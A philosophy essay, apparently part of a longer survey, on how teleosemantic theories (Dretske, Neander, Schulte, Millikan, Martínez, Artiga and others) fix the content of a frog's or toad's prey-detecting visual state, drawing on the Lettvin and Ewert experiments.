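Millikan and Papineau work out what a signal means from what happens when another system acts on it. Fred Dretske instead held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so on his approach we look for a state's content among the things that the system producing it can detect. Karen Neander developed this approach in the most detail, and on her theory the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving.

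### What indicating requires

On Dretske's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a state of type R indicates that C is the case only if C is the case and the probability of C given R is 1 under certain background conditions, which Dretske called channel conditions. For example, a doorbell's ring indicates that someone is pressing the button as long as the wiring is sound, because then nothing else makes the bell ring.

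Dretske's requirement that the probability of food given the state be 1 is hard to meet. On the selected-effects theory, the frog's state can have the function of indicating food only if such states did indicate food in the past. In the invented pond, 980 of 1,000 snaps caught something edible, so the probability of food given the state was 0.98 and, strictly speaking, no ancestral state indicated food. Dretske could make the absence of inedible specks a channel condition, but he would then have to justify treating it as background without assuming that the state is about food. Millikan's theory avoids this difficulty because it allows for frequent false alarms.

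It is also unclear how indicating could be a function at all. Selected-effects functions are things that a trait does. When a fly causes a state in the frog's brain, being caused by the fly is not something the state does. Martínez writes in a review of *A Mark of the Mental* that Neander designed her notion of a response function to meet this worry.

### Response functions

In Neander's sense, a mechanism responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. Many animals produce melatonin when the light fades, and the melatonin makes them sleepy. An animal that produced it at dawn, or at random times, would presumably do worse, so selection can favour a gland for producing melatonin in response to fading light. The gland's function then includes a cause, fading light, as well as an effect, melatonin production. Similarly, a visual system may have the function of entering a state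 Neander calls RED in response to red things. RED then has the content that something red is present.

Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, offers her theory only for sensory-perceptual representations, the states that perceptual systems produce. A representation R of this kind, produced by a system S, has the content "C is present" if it meets two conditions:

1. Selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs.
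2. If selection favoured S for producing Rs in response both to Cs and to items closer to R in the causal chain, it favoured the responses to the closer items because they were a means of responding to Cs, and not the other way round.

The second clause is meant to handle things like light on the retina. The first clause is enough to separate the three candidate contents in the frog case, because selection can favour a system only for sensitivities that earlier systems of its type had.

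Neander uses a counterfactual test, which Balthazar sets out in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, to find out which property of a thing a system is sensitive to. Suppose an event with two properties, D and Q, causes R. It causes R in virtue of D rather than Q if R would still have occurred had the event kept D but lacked Q, and would not have occurred had it kept Q but lacked D.

For the frog, let D be the property of being small, dark and moving, and Q the property of being food. A small, dark, moving pellet produces the state although it is not food, and pale, motionless food does not produce it. So when a fly set off the state in an ancestral frog, it did so because it was small, dark and moving, not because it was food. By the same test, being a fly was not the cause either. No ancestral frog's visual system was sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have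 favoured the system for being sensitive to it.

Sober's test left both "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" as candidates. Neander's test separates them because it depends on what made the visual system produce the state, rather than on what made snapping beneficial.

This content is narrower than the set of things that can trigger the state. Brain damage might let other things trigger it, but they are not part of its content, because selection never favoured the visual system for responding to them.

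The first clause also keeps "not infected" out of the content, because the frogs' visual systems could not detect infection. Millikan found it hard to exclude. Martínez reports that Neander treats the invented property "grue" in the same way. A thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before 2040, or else it is blue. Every green thing that our ancestors saw was also grue. But a system that responded to grue as such would have to change its responses in 2040, and our visual systems cannot track the date.

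Colours raise a further problem, because a person can see a shade of blue that no ancestor saw. Selection cannot have favoured anyone's visual system for responding to that shade. Neander therefore also requires that some of the similarities and differences among a system's states mirror those among the things they represent. A visual system can then have the function of producing a matching state for any shade in a range, much as the bees' system of dances covers locations that no bee has signalled before.

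Millikan accepts that mechanisms can have response functions. Martínez points out that Millikan's 1984 book already gave an example, a chameleon's device for matching its skin colour to whatever it sits on. Millikan and Neander disagree about which functions determine content.

### How much can the frog get wrong?

On Neander's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand does, because the hand is large and looming. The theory therefore allows for error, which some early writers on teleosemantics assumed was possible only if the frog's state meant "food" or "fly".

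The theory would be weaker if only damaged animals could be wrong. Illusions of colour contrast, in which a patch's surroundings change the colour it appears to be, are better examples of error. If a grey patch on a green background produces RED in a healthy person, RED is false, because selection favoured the visual system for responding to red things. Similarly, if a distant bird cast a small enough image on a healthy frog's retina to set off the state, the frog would be wrong, because the bird is not small.

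Many people will still feel that something has gone wrong when a frog fills its stomach with pellets. Neander can agree that the frog's prey-catching has failed, because the frog has not been fed, and deny only that its visual state was false. This seems reasonable, since we do not usually say that someone who bites into a wax apple has misperceived its colour and shape.

Neander and Peter Schulte also argue that contents like "small, dark and moving" fit vision science better than "food" does. According to mainstream theories of vision, a visual system represents the surface features of objects first, and only then the hidden properties that matter directly to survival. On Millikan's theory, some animals would represent the hidden property without representing any surface features.

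The kimus' state B means that something red is there, which is the content Pietroski wanted. The absence of snorfs explains why their mechanism spread, but the mechanism responds to red things whether or not snorfs are nearby.

### Why the fly and not the light

A fly produces the frog's state R only by reflecting light, which stimulates retinal cells, which then send activity along the optic nerve. Neander accepts that selection favoured the visual system for responding to all of these. If selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both. So with only the first clause, R would be about the light and the retina as well as the thing in the pond.

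In the second clause, "by" marks one response as the means to another. The frog's visual system responds to the fly by responding to the light, and not the other way round, since the light reaches the eye after it leaves the fly. The clause therefore excludes the light from the content. It also excludes the activity in the retina, since the system responds to the light by responding to that activity, and it excludes the activity in the optic nerve for the same reason. This leaves the small, dark, moving thing as the content.

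This solution does not require the frog to learn anything, so it also covers innate perceptual systems, which Dretske's 1986 solution seemed to exclude. But Martínez thinks that it conflicts with another of Neander's arguments. She sometimes says that content should match the discriminations an animal really makes, and not ones that it merely approximates. Martínez replies with a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. If a thing X affects a state R only through the light L, then

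I(L; R) ≥ I(X; R),

where I measures how much we learn about one item by finding out about the other. The state always carries at least as much information about the light as about the thing that reflected it.

Suppose that 100 small, dark, moving things pass a frog, and that 90 of them produce a certain pattern of light at its eye. Shadows and reflections produce the same pattern another 10 times. If a state in the frog occurs exactly when the pattern does, it occurs 100 times, but a small, dark, moving thing is present for only 90 of them. If we require exact discrimination, the frog discriminates patterns of light, and it discriminates small, dark, moving things only approximately.

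On Neander's definition, one event carries information about another if the other caused it, so the theorem does not refute her second clause. But the theorem does make it risky for her to argue against "food" by requiring exact discrimination, because that standard would also count against the fly. Her better argument is that food value played no part in causing the state.

### Does the second clause reach too far?

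According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the second clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea. One reason for concern is that the first clause limits content to what the visual system is sensitive to, whereas the second moves it outwards, from the nerves to the light and then to the thing in the pond. If responding to the light is a means of responding to a small, dark, moving thing, then responding to that thing might be a means of responding to food, and the content would move outwards again.

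Neander replies that the second clause is used only to choose between candidates that already satisfy the first. Food does not satisfy it, because food value does not cause the state. Martínez doubts that this settles it, because what we count as a cause depends on the context. In some contexts we can properly say that toads respond to bugs by responding to how they look. Lettvin and his colleagues, whose 1959 study of frog vision is the work the philosophers' example is loosely based on, described a system for detecting bugs. If we talk this way, bugs satisfy the first clause and the second clause makes them the content.

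The counterfactual test seems to give Neander a reply, since a bug that looked different would not have produced the state. However, the same test excludes the fly when applied to the fly and the light. The right pattern of light would have produced the state without a fly, and a fly that sent no light to the eye would not have produced it. Neander therefore has to use the test only to choose between two properties of the same event, and use the second clause to choose between different links in the causal chain.

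Schulte defends the consistency of Neander's view, but one of his examples makes these two jobs hard to keep apart. Garson describes it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. In it, certain insects turn red whenever they eat potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The potassium makes the insect red, the red surface affects the light, and the light leads to a state in the toad's brain. So potassium, unlike the food value of a fly, is one of the causes of the state. The toad responds to potassium by responding to redness, not the reverse, so under the second clause the state means that something rich in potassium is present.

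This is a problem for Neander, who holds that perceptual states represent surface properties, not hidden ones. She could treat redness and high potassium as two properties of one insect and apply the counterfactual test. That would exclude potassium, because a potassium-rich insect that stayed brown would not have produced the state. But the potassium comes before the redness in a causal chain, much as the fly comes before the light, and she would need a reason to treat the two chains differently. Garson thinks she must either change the clause or accept that perceptual states can represent hidden properties.

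Schulte suspects that real animals raise the problem too, for instance in their sense of smell. An animal smells something by detecting airborne molecules that some source gave off, so the second clause might imply that the animal's perception represents the source, even where that seems wrong.

### Perceptual constancy

Schulte replaces Neander's second clause with a condition about perceptual constancy. A perceptual system has constancy when its states stay the same as long as the object does, even though the stimulation of the sense organs varies. For example, a tennis ball does not seem to shrink as it flies away from you, although its image on your retina shrinks.

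Schulte's main example is a toad that responds to elongated objects 1 cm high. Such an object takes up 2 degrees of the toad's visual field at about 29 cm and 32 degrees at about 1.7 cm. The same state occurs in both cases, so no single image size normally causes it. According to Schulte, the state is about the object because an object of that size is present on every normal occasion.

This still allows the state to represent a long disjunction, such as "an image of 2 degrees, or one of 3 degrees, or one of 4 degrees", because the disjunction as a whole was also present on every normal occasion. Schulte therefore adds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, by which he means the least disjunctive. If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate of them. This rules out richness in potassium as the content, because redness is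 equally natural and closer to the toad.

Garson raises three objections. First, he sees no argument for allowing only constancy to connect many inputs to one state. Dretske had already argued in 1986 that if an animal can detect something in several ways, its state is about that thing and not about any of the intermediate signs. If either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can produce the same state in a kangaroo rat, that state is about the snake. Second, Garson thinks the naturalness condition is ad hoc, and he prefers Dretske's appeal to an animal's ability to keep learning new signs of a snake. Third, he argues that everyone agrees the state is about the insect, so choosing between redness and potassium is a question of which property it represents the insect as having, not a distality problem.

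How serious the first objection is depends on what we want the theory to explain. Schulte is explaining perceptual states, so it may be reasonable for him to ignore states that combine several senses, though Garson thinks a more general theory is better. The charge that the naturalness condition is ad hoc seems more serious, because without that condition, constancy does not exclude the list of retinal images.

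### Balthazar's challenge from colour

Balthazar argues that Schulte's solution fails even with the naturalness condition, because of how constancy mechanisms work. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface is the amount falling on the surface multiplied by the proportion it reflects. A white surface in dim light can therefore send the eye the same amount of light as a grey surface in bright light. To see colours correctly, a visual system has to separate the two factors when it receives only their product.

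One simple method, proposed early on, is to treat the brightest region in view as white and judge every other region relative to it. Balthazar imagines a viewer who uses this method and sees only two surfaces. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it. Surface B is middle grey and reflects half. The numbers below are in arbitrary units.

| Lighting | Light falling on A | Light falling on B | Light reaching the eye from A | Light reaching the eye from B | What looks white |
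|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A, correctly |
| Dim and even | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A, correctly |
| Uneven | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B, wrongly |

When the even lighting dims, the light from A falls by half, but A still looks white, so the viewer has colour constancy. On Schulte's reasoning, the experience of white is about the white surface because no single amount of light was present both times. But the light from A was the brightest in view both times, and the mechanism uses this property of the light at the eye. In uneven lighting, the grey surface sends the brightest light and looks white. A white surface never produces the experience in this viewer unless it sends the brightest light.

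If the viewer's ancestors saw white surfaces under many kinds of even lighting, each successful case involved both a white surface and a brightest region of light. Balthazar concludes that responding to the brightest light is as much the visual system's function as responding to white surfaces. Human vision is surely more complicated, but he argues that leading models of colour constancy also estimate the colours of surfaces from some feature of the incoming light. A more realistic model would replace "the brightest" with a more complex property of the light, which would still be present whenever the mechanism worked.

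Schulte might answer that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest region in view, which depends on comparing one region with others. Balthazar replies that the surface properties that produce colour also involve comparisons. A surface's effect on light depends on relations between its electrons' energy levels. An electron absorbs light of a certain energy only if that energy equals the gap between the electron's present level and a higher, vacant one. A material with gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts, for example, absorbs light of those energies and reflects the rest.

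We could say instead that the visual system responds to a surface's general disposition to reflect certain proportions of light. That sounds less relational, but surfaces can have this disposition for very different reasons. Electrons absorb part of the light in some surfaces, while in others, structures about the size of a wavelength of light make parts of it cancel out. Philosophers disagree about whether a property with such different physical causes is natural, so naturalness doesn't clearly favour the surface over the light.

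Balthazar's example is a good objection to Schulte, but it does not obviously count against Neander's original second clause. The viewer's visual system responds to white surfaces by responding to the brightest light, not the other way round, so by her clause the content is the surface. The problem with her clause was that it could place the content too far out, at the potassium inside an insect, while Schulte's conditions may not place it as far out as the surface. A theorist might keep Neander's clause and add a separate reason for stopping at surfaces, but that reason could not simply be that we find those contents more plausible.

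### Motion and distance

The first clause also has problems, because some things we seem to perceive may not cause our perceptual states. E. J. Green's objection concerns motion. When you watch a ball roll across a table, you seem to see one thing moving from place to place. Green argues that on Neander's theory, your visual state represents only that something is in one place, then that something is in the next place, and so on.

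People can see a single moving light when stationary lights flash one after another in neighbouring places. If a visual system responds in the same way to a moving object and to a suitable series of stationary ones, the counterfactual test suggests that its state depends on the series and not on the movement. Seeing the flashing lights as a moving light would then be a correct perception instead of an illusion. The standard description of what the frog's visual state represents would also change, from "small, dark and moving" to something like "small and dark, and first here, then there".

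Todd Ganson objects that visual systems can use cues that correlate with an object's distance but are not caused by it. Suppose that in some animal's habitat red berries grow on nearby bushes and yellow ones on distant trees, and that the animal's visual system has evolved to use a berry's colour to judge its distance. The distance does not cause the colour, since moving a red berry further away would not turn it yellow. The animal's state seems to represent distance, but its visual system responds to colour, so on Neander's theory the state could not represent distance by this route.

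A natural repair would require only that a system have the function of producing states that correlate with a property, whether or not the property causes them. The animal could then represent distance. But the frog's state also correlates with food, and selection favoured the frog's visual system partly because of that correlation. The repair would therefore make "food" a candidate for the state's content again, and so bring back the problem that Neander introduced the causal requirement to solve.

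### Why the theory stops at perception

Tomorrow cannot cause a thought about tomorrow, because it has not happened yet. Millikan and others have pointed out that such representations do not fit a causal theory. Neander can reply that the concept of tomorrow is not a sensory-perceptual representation, so her theory does not apply to it. Her theory covers what we see and hear, as well as states we are not aware of, such as those that track the orientation of edges in early vision, but not the concepts involved in beliefs and desires.

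This restriction is reasonable, since one theory need not explain everything, but it leaves out much of what teleosemantics was meant to explain. Joan's false belief that there is a cat in the garden is not a perceptual state in Neander's sense, though perceptual states helped to produce it. Those states might correctly represent something small and furry with pointed ears. To explain why her belief is about cats, and so why the fox makes it false, Neander would need an account of how concepts get their contents.

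## Can experiments on frogs and toads decide between these answers?

The rival accounts of the frog's state rely on factual claims about frogs, for example that a pellet can set off a snap and that a frog's eyes cannot detect nutrients. Biologists have studied such matters since the 1950s, and both Neander and her critics appeal to their results. The two best-known sets of experiments are those of Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues on frogs and those of Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues, mainly on toads.

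### What a frog's optic nerve responds to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) report that frogs hunt by sight and will starve to death among food that does not move. Frogs will also leap at a bit of dangled meat, or at any other small object that moves like an insect or a worm.

Lettvin and colleagues wanted to find out what a frog's eye sends to its brain. They laid a frog on a cork platform and recorded from single fibres of its optic nerve, or from the endings of those fibres in the optic tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain. Earlier researchers had used small spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to show the frog things it might eat or flee from. They placed a grey metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the eye. Small magnets held objects against its inner surface, and the researchers moved them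 with a larger magnet outside.

They found four main groups of fibres. Three respond, roughly, to sharp edges, to moving edges and to dimming. The fourth group, which they call convexity detectors, is the one that matters to philosophers. Each of these fibres covers a patch of the frog's view and fires when a small dark object, up to about 3 degrees across, moves into that patch. It keeps firing if the object stops there. When they moved a dark square, 8 degrees on a side, into a patch about 7 degrees wide, the fibre fired if a corner entered first but not if a straight edge did. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response unless they cast a slight shadow.

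In another test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers seven inches from the frog's eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, it did not respond. So the fibre responds only when something small moves relative to its background, as an insect in the grass does.

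Lettvin and colleagues admit that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and ask whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. But they officially named each fibre after the quality of a stimulus that excites it most, and by this rule the fibres detect convexity. The recordings support both descriptions, since the experiment did not separate being a bug from looking like one. The frogs were also lying still, so the recordings do not show how the firing of these fibres leads the frog to snap.

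### Worms and antiworms

Ewert's experiments connect the cells to behaviour. A common toad that notices prey first turns towards it, and may then follow it, fix its eyes on it, snap, gulp and wipe its mouth. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, used the number of turns per minute to measure how strongly a toad treats something as prey.

The stimuli were black shapes that moved against a white background, 70 mm from the toad's eyes. The experimenters started with a square with 2.5 mm sides and made it 2, 4, 8 or 10 times as long, either along or across its direction of movement. Shapes lengthened along that direction look like crawling worms, and the laboratory called those lengthened across it antiworms. The longest worm and the longest antiworm were the same 25 mm by 2.5 mm stripe, turned through a right angle.

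Twenty toads took part. They turned towards worms much more readily than towards antiworms of the same size, and the longer the antiworm, the less often they turned. Ewert and colleagues express the difference as

D = (R(worm) − R(antiworm)) / (R(worm) + R(antiworm)),

where R is the average response. If toads turned 30 times a minute towards a worm and 10 times towards the matching antiworm (invented figures), D would be 0.5. If they never turned towards the antiworm, it would be 1.

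The experimenters also recorded from cells in the retina, the tectum and the pretectal thalamus, a region in front of the tectum. They then compared the firing rate of each class of cell with the toads' turning rate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates changed in step as the stripe got longer.

| Class of cell | Cells recorded | Correlation with turning, antiworms | Correlation with turning, worms |
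|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, R2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Retina, R3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Retina, R4 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Pretectal thalamus, TH3 | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Tectum, T5(1) | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tectum, T5(2) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The results with worms do not distinguish the classes of cell at all. With antiworms, the T5(2) cells match the toads' behaviour best. These correlations come from only five stripe lengths in each direction, so a value of 0.9 is less impressive than it would be in a larger data set. The experimenters also recorded from paralysed toads but measured turning in toads that were free to turn.

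Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises later recordings from freely moving toads, which help with the second problem. When a worm entered the part of the view that a T5(2) cell covers, the cell's firing rate rose steeply, and the toad turned shortly after the peak. An antiworm produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer of the tectum that contains these cells makes a toad perform prey-catching movements when there is nothing to catch.

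Ewert explains the preference for worms by two pathways to the T5(2) cells, one through the tectum that excites them and one from the pretectal thalamus that inhibits them. Length across the direction of movement increases the inhibition, so an antiworm largely silences the cells. When the experimenters destroyed the pretectal thalamus on one side, the cells on that side fired extremely strongly and the toad no longer distinguished worms from antiworms. If a toad with this damage tries to catch an antiworm, it makes an error even on Neander's theory, as does the brain-damaged frog that snaps at a hand.

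Tadpoles of the common toad eat plants and do not discriminate worms from antiworms, but young toads do so after metamorphosis, even if they have never caught prey. The ability then matures. So natural selection, not individual learning, presumably gave the cells their original function. Experience can still alter the response. For example, hand-fed toads may start to treat the hand as prey. The response also varies by season, since males stop hunting in spring and turn towards females.

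### Small, dark and moving?

A toad responds to shape in relation to movement, so the same stripe can be excellent prey or hardly prey at all, depending on which way it travels. The usual philosophical description of the trigger class, "small, dark, moving things", leaves this out, and darkness is not essential. Toads also distinguish white worms from white antiworms on a black background, though less sharply. They snap at the front end of a black stripe but at the back end of a white one, so they usually miss the white one. Ewert adds that the preference for worms is strongest in common toads and weakest in water frogs, so we should be careful about treating Lettvin's frogs and Ewert's toads as the same animal.

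The experiments also bear on the distality problem. The 2.5 mm square took up about 2 degrees of the toad's view at 70 mm. At 250 mm, an object would have to be nearly 9 mm across to take up the same angle. If a cell responds to the image on the retina, these two objects should affect it equally. In freely moving toads, retinal cells did respond to the visual angle, but tectal cells responded to an object's real size. (In paralysed toads, both had responded to the angle.)

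Schulte's account of content, which relies on perceptual constancy, therefore has some support from real tectal cells. The result counts against the idea that a T5(2) cell represents an image of some fixed size. It does not rule out that the cell represents a more complicated property of the stimulation, one that is present whenever the toad judges size correctly. Balthazar's argument about colour gives us reason to look for such a property. The answer also depends on which state we are asking about, since a theory could reasonably give a retinal fibre and a T5(2) cell different contents.

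### Contents that explain what toads do

Neander uses Ewert's work to argue that the toad's state represents visible features. She holds that a theory of content should serve the sciences that explain perception, and the explanation of how toads pick out prey refers to size, shape and movement, not nutrients. So on her view, the content of T5(2) firing is something like "there is a small thing there that is long in the direction in which it is moving".

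The stripes make this argument quite persuasive. Toads turned towards the worm and largely ignored the antiworm, although both were the same piece of material and equally useless as food, so food value can't explain the difference.

Peter Schulte turned this way of arguing into a general test in *How Frogs See the World* (2012). Philosophers had often relied on intuition about what frogs represent, which he considers a dubious strategy. He proposes asking instead whether the contents a theory assigns to mental states fit our best scientific explanations of what animals do. This test suits theories that are meant to say what mental states are, whatever our everyday judgements about them.

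According to Schulte, Millikan's theory fails the test for the frog because the content it assigns includes being frog food, when it should instead include being small, dark and moving.

To apply the test, however, we have to decide which explanation counts. One question is why a toad turned towards one stripe and not the other, and to answer it we have to mention visible features. Another is why there are toads that turn towards such things at all, and to answer that we have to mention food. Schulte can reply that the second question is about evolution, and that we can answer it by giving the function of the mechanism without assigning any content to its states. That seems right, and it gives him a reason to prefer the first question. But a third question is what a toad is doing when it turns, follows, snaps and gulps, and the natural answer is that it is hunting.

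### Do frogs recognise prey?

Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, starts from this third question. He agrees with Neander and Schulte that contents should come from science, but he thinks they have misread the scientists. Ewert described an object that a toad has "recognized as prey", and David Ingle, who studied frogs, described how they discriminate "appropriate prey". On Withrington's reading, the animal recognises the prey itself. The visible features explain how it does this, and nutrition explains why the ability evolved. He allows that other contents, such as visible features, may be useful for describing the steps of visual processing.

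Withrington's own theory, causal-behavioral teleosemantics, combines a condition from Millikan with one from Neander. A state's content must be among the Normal conditions for the success of whatever uses the state, and also among the things that caused the state on the occasions that led to selection. If several things qualify, the content is the one that matters most to the benefit that selection favoured. Suppose, as Fodor did, that a frog eats only flies. It gets nutritious things by catching flies, catches flies by catching small moving objects, and catches those by snapping when a small moving image appears on its retina. Nutritious things matter most to the benefit, but Withrington excludes them because being nutritious does not cause the state. Flies come next, and he thinks they do cause it, so the state is about flies. For real frogs, which eat various animals, it is about prey.

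Withrington's theory differs from the others in how it treats a frog that leaps at dangled meat. If the frog's state means "food", the frog is right. It is also right if the state means "something small, dark and moving", provided the meat is small and dark. On Withrington's theory the frog is wrong, because meat on a string is not a prey animal. Many people would probably agree that the frog has been fooled, and Lettvin and colleagues use that word.

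But Withrington's reason for excluding food seems to exclude flies as well. He cites the frog that starves among motionless food to show that nutrients do not cause the state. A frog would presumably also ignore a motionless fly, and a moving pellet sets off the state without being a fly. He answers that living flies caused the motion of the specks that mattered for selection, so flies belong in the causal explanation. But a fly's flight depends on its muscles and energy stores, which are also much of what nourishes a frog. Withrington could say that these power the flight, but not *because* they are good for frogs. That is true, but he would then be applying a stricter test to food than to flies.

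The scientists' words are also weaker evidence than Withrington needs. Ewert prefers to call T5(2) cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors", since they respond to other things besides worms. He says "prey" because their firing measures how probably a stimulus fits a category of shapes, whose limits he finds from the toads' own behaviour, and a cardboard stripe can fit that category perfectly. Elsewhere he describes the category as covering potential prey animals that move along the length of their bodies, such as beetles, woodlice and millipedes, which is closer to what Withrington wants. Wang and Arbib (1991) write instead that the firing of a T5(2) cell signals a "worm-like stimulus". None of these writers was trying to choose between the philosophers' candidates, so what their explanations require is safer evidence than the nouns they use.

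### Causes and contents

Millikan can accept all of these measurements. She holds that what causes a state and what it represents are different questions, a distinction she also draws for the tortoise that thinks there is chow over there. Ewert's experiments varied the visible features of stimuli that had no food value. Such experiments can show which features make the cells fire, but they don't test content if content depends on what the consumer needed in the past. A supporter of Millikan might also point out that the toad's turn leads to snapping and gulping, and that gulping is useless unless there is food in its mouth.

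This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to support as well as harder to refute, because the way a toad's brain works would then be no evidence for or against "food". Millikan's verdict would depend on her general account of content and on the history of selection. Field studies could tell us something about that history by counting how many of the small moving things around a toad are edible. But if nearly all of them were edible prey animals, "food", "prey" and "worm-like thing" would all fit the count, much as several descriptions fitted the thousand snaps.

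Withrington reports that in 2023 Millikan tentatively suggested that the frog's state may represent an opportunity for "catching and swallowing", rather than a small moving thing, a fly or food. She reasoned that nothing in the frog uses information about what it is catching. This fits the experiments well, because a toad treats a suitable stripe just as it treats a worm. But a frog can catch and swallow a pellet, so its state would apparently be correct when it snaps at one. Withrington doubts that Millikan intends this. Millikan could avoid it by requiring that the opportunity be one for getting nourishment, but then the content would include food again.

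## Could content be the kind of thing that was actually there?

If the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing", its signal is true more often, but if it means "food", a true signal brings more benefit on average. In the invented pond, "small, dark, moving thing" would be true on all 1,000 snaps, which brought an average of 9.78 units each. "Food" would be true on only 980 of them, but those brought 10 units each. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, credits this way of framing the choice to Martínez.

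Frogs benefited from snapping because things that looked a certain way were usually food. Nicholas Agar, Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga each use this connection to avoid choosing between appearance and food.

### Small, dark, moving food

Agar proposed in 1993 that content combines what the animal can detect with what benefits it. The frog's state would then mean something like "there is small, dark, moving food here". Snapping at a pellet would be an error because a pellet is not food, but snapping at any small, dark, moving insect that is edible would be correct, even if it isn't a fly.

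Adding the prey's appearance to "food" makes little difference in practice. A healthy frog's detector responds almost only to small, dark, moving things, so Agar's content, "small, dark, moving food", is true on the same 980 snaps as "food". The two differ when something else triggers the detector. If a brain-damaged frog snapped at a large, pale piece of meat, "food" would be true and Agar's content would be false. Schulte would accept only the "small, dark, moving" part, given his argument in *How Frogs See the World*.

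It is also unclear why the combination should stop at these properties. The prey that fed ancestral frogs was also free of poison, and catching it increased their fitness. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, takes Agar to hold that an animal represents all the properties that a simple teleosemantic theory allows. He objects that no scientist would describe a signal as meaning "black, non-poisoned, nutritious, fitness-enhancing thing". Such a content may be determinate, but that isn't enough, since a theory on which every mental state meant "today is Tuesday", an example he takes from Neander, would also make content determinate. Agar could include just one property that the visual system detects and one that the consumer needs, but he would then have to say whether the consumer needs food or uninfected food, which was Millikan's problem.

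### What keeps the properties together

Martínez looks instead for whatever kept the prey's appearance and its food value together. He uses the idea of a homeostatic property cluster, which the philosopher Richard Boyd developed to explain what some natural kinds are. Such a cluster is a group of properties that often occur together because something keeps them together. Tigers, for example, usually have stripes, four legs and sharp teeth. None of these is essential, since a three-legged tiger is still a tiger, but they tend to occur together because tigers breed with tigers and pass on the genes that produce them. On Boyd's view, the properties in a cluster may favour one another's presence, an underlying process may maintain them, or both.

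In *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, Martínez (2010) applies this to a frog that lives on flies. We can find the content of the frog's state in three steps.

1. Start with the properties whose regular occurrence together made the detector useful, such as being small and dark and being nutritious. Martínez calls these the seed.
2. Find the mechanism that kept these properties together around the frog's ancestors for as long as selection took. In this case it is the reproduction of flies.
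3. Add the other properties that the same mechanism keeps together with the seed, such as having a fly's DNA.

The cluster and the mechanism together make up a kind, for which the English word is "fly". The frog's state therefore means that there is a fly around. If we had started from a different seed, such as being dark and free of poison, we would normally have reached the same kind.

Adding the other properties matters because different animals may benefit from different properties of the same kind. Suppose dogs eat cats and cats eat mice. A dog's cat detector evolved because cats are nutritious for dogs, and a mouse's because cats are dangerous to mice. If the content included only the properties that mattered to selection, the two animals would represent different kinds, but on Martínez's account both represent cats.

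The second step needs a restriction, because more than one mechanism may keep the same properties together. If the whole Earth were one self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis has it, that system would maintain flies along with the planet's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised mechanism. Let K(H) be the set of properties that a mechanism H keeps together with the seed. The specialised mechanism H* is the one for which

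K(H*) ⊆ K(H) for every such mechanism H.

H* brings in nothing that the other mechanisms leave out. He allows that there may be no such mechanism in some cases, and that the theory would then need refining.

This account handles infected flies better than Millikan's does. An infected fly is still a fly, so a snap at one is correct, and we do not have to decide how much the content includes about the prey's health. The male hoverfly is a harder case because the same reproductive process produces both males and females, so it is not obvious why the male's signal should mean "female hoverfly" and not just "hoverfly".

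Martínez also has to explain why the result counts as content. He answers that saying what a representation is about is a short way of explaining why it exists. Frogs have their detector because visible and useful properties went together in their surroundings, and "fly" identifies the thing that united them.

Artiga accepts much of this but has two objections. First, the light that reaches the frog's eye also regularly accompanies food, and Martínez's recipe does not exclude it from the seed. The final cluster might then be an odd mixture of flies and light. Second, animals seem to represent things that may not be homeostatic property clusters, such as redness. Either redness is such a cluster after all, or we need a separate theory for content that doesn't involve clusters.

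Neander had already made a similar point about colour in reply to theories that appeal to natural kinds. Birds have an innate preference for ripe fruit, and sometimes for mates with vivid red tails, so presumably they represent colours. Martínez replies that colours may be real kinds after all, sustained by physical laws. He adds that a state whose only effect was to lead a bird to ripe fruit and suitable mates would mean "ripe fruit or suitable mate". His position is consistent, but colour vision usually serves many other purposes, and a list of everything it has helped birds to find would be a strange account of what they see.

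### Artiga's dragonflies

Dragonflies have a set of neurons that fire only when a target about 1 or 2 degrees across moves in a certain direction through a particular part of their visual field. When these neurons fire, the dragonfly quickly sets off on a course that lets it catch its prey about 95 per cent of the time. Artiga supposes, for simplicity, that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. His theory gives the content of the firing in three steps.

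1. Identify a sender and a receiver that have the appropriate functions. Here the sender is the set of neurons, and the receiver is the motor system that steers the dragonfly.
2. List the properties that the least detailed Normal explanation of the receiver's past successes must mention, and that tend to occur together. Artiga's list is being a mosquito, flying, being small, being nutritious and not being poisoned.
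3. Find the property on the list that best explains why the others tend to occur with it. This is the content.

The first two steps come from Millikan, and they keep the light at the eye off the list, as they did for the frog.

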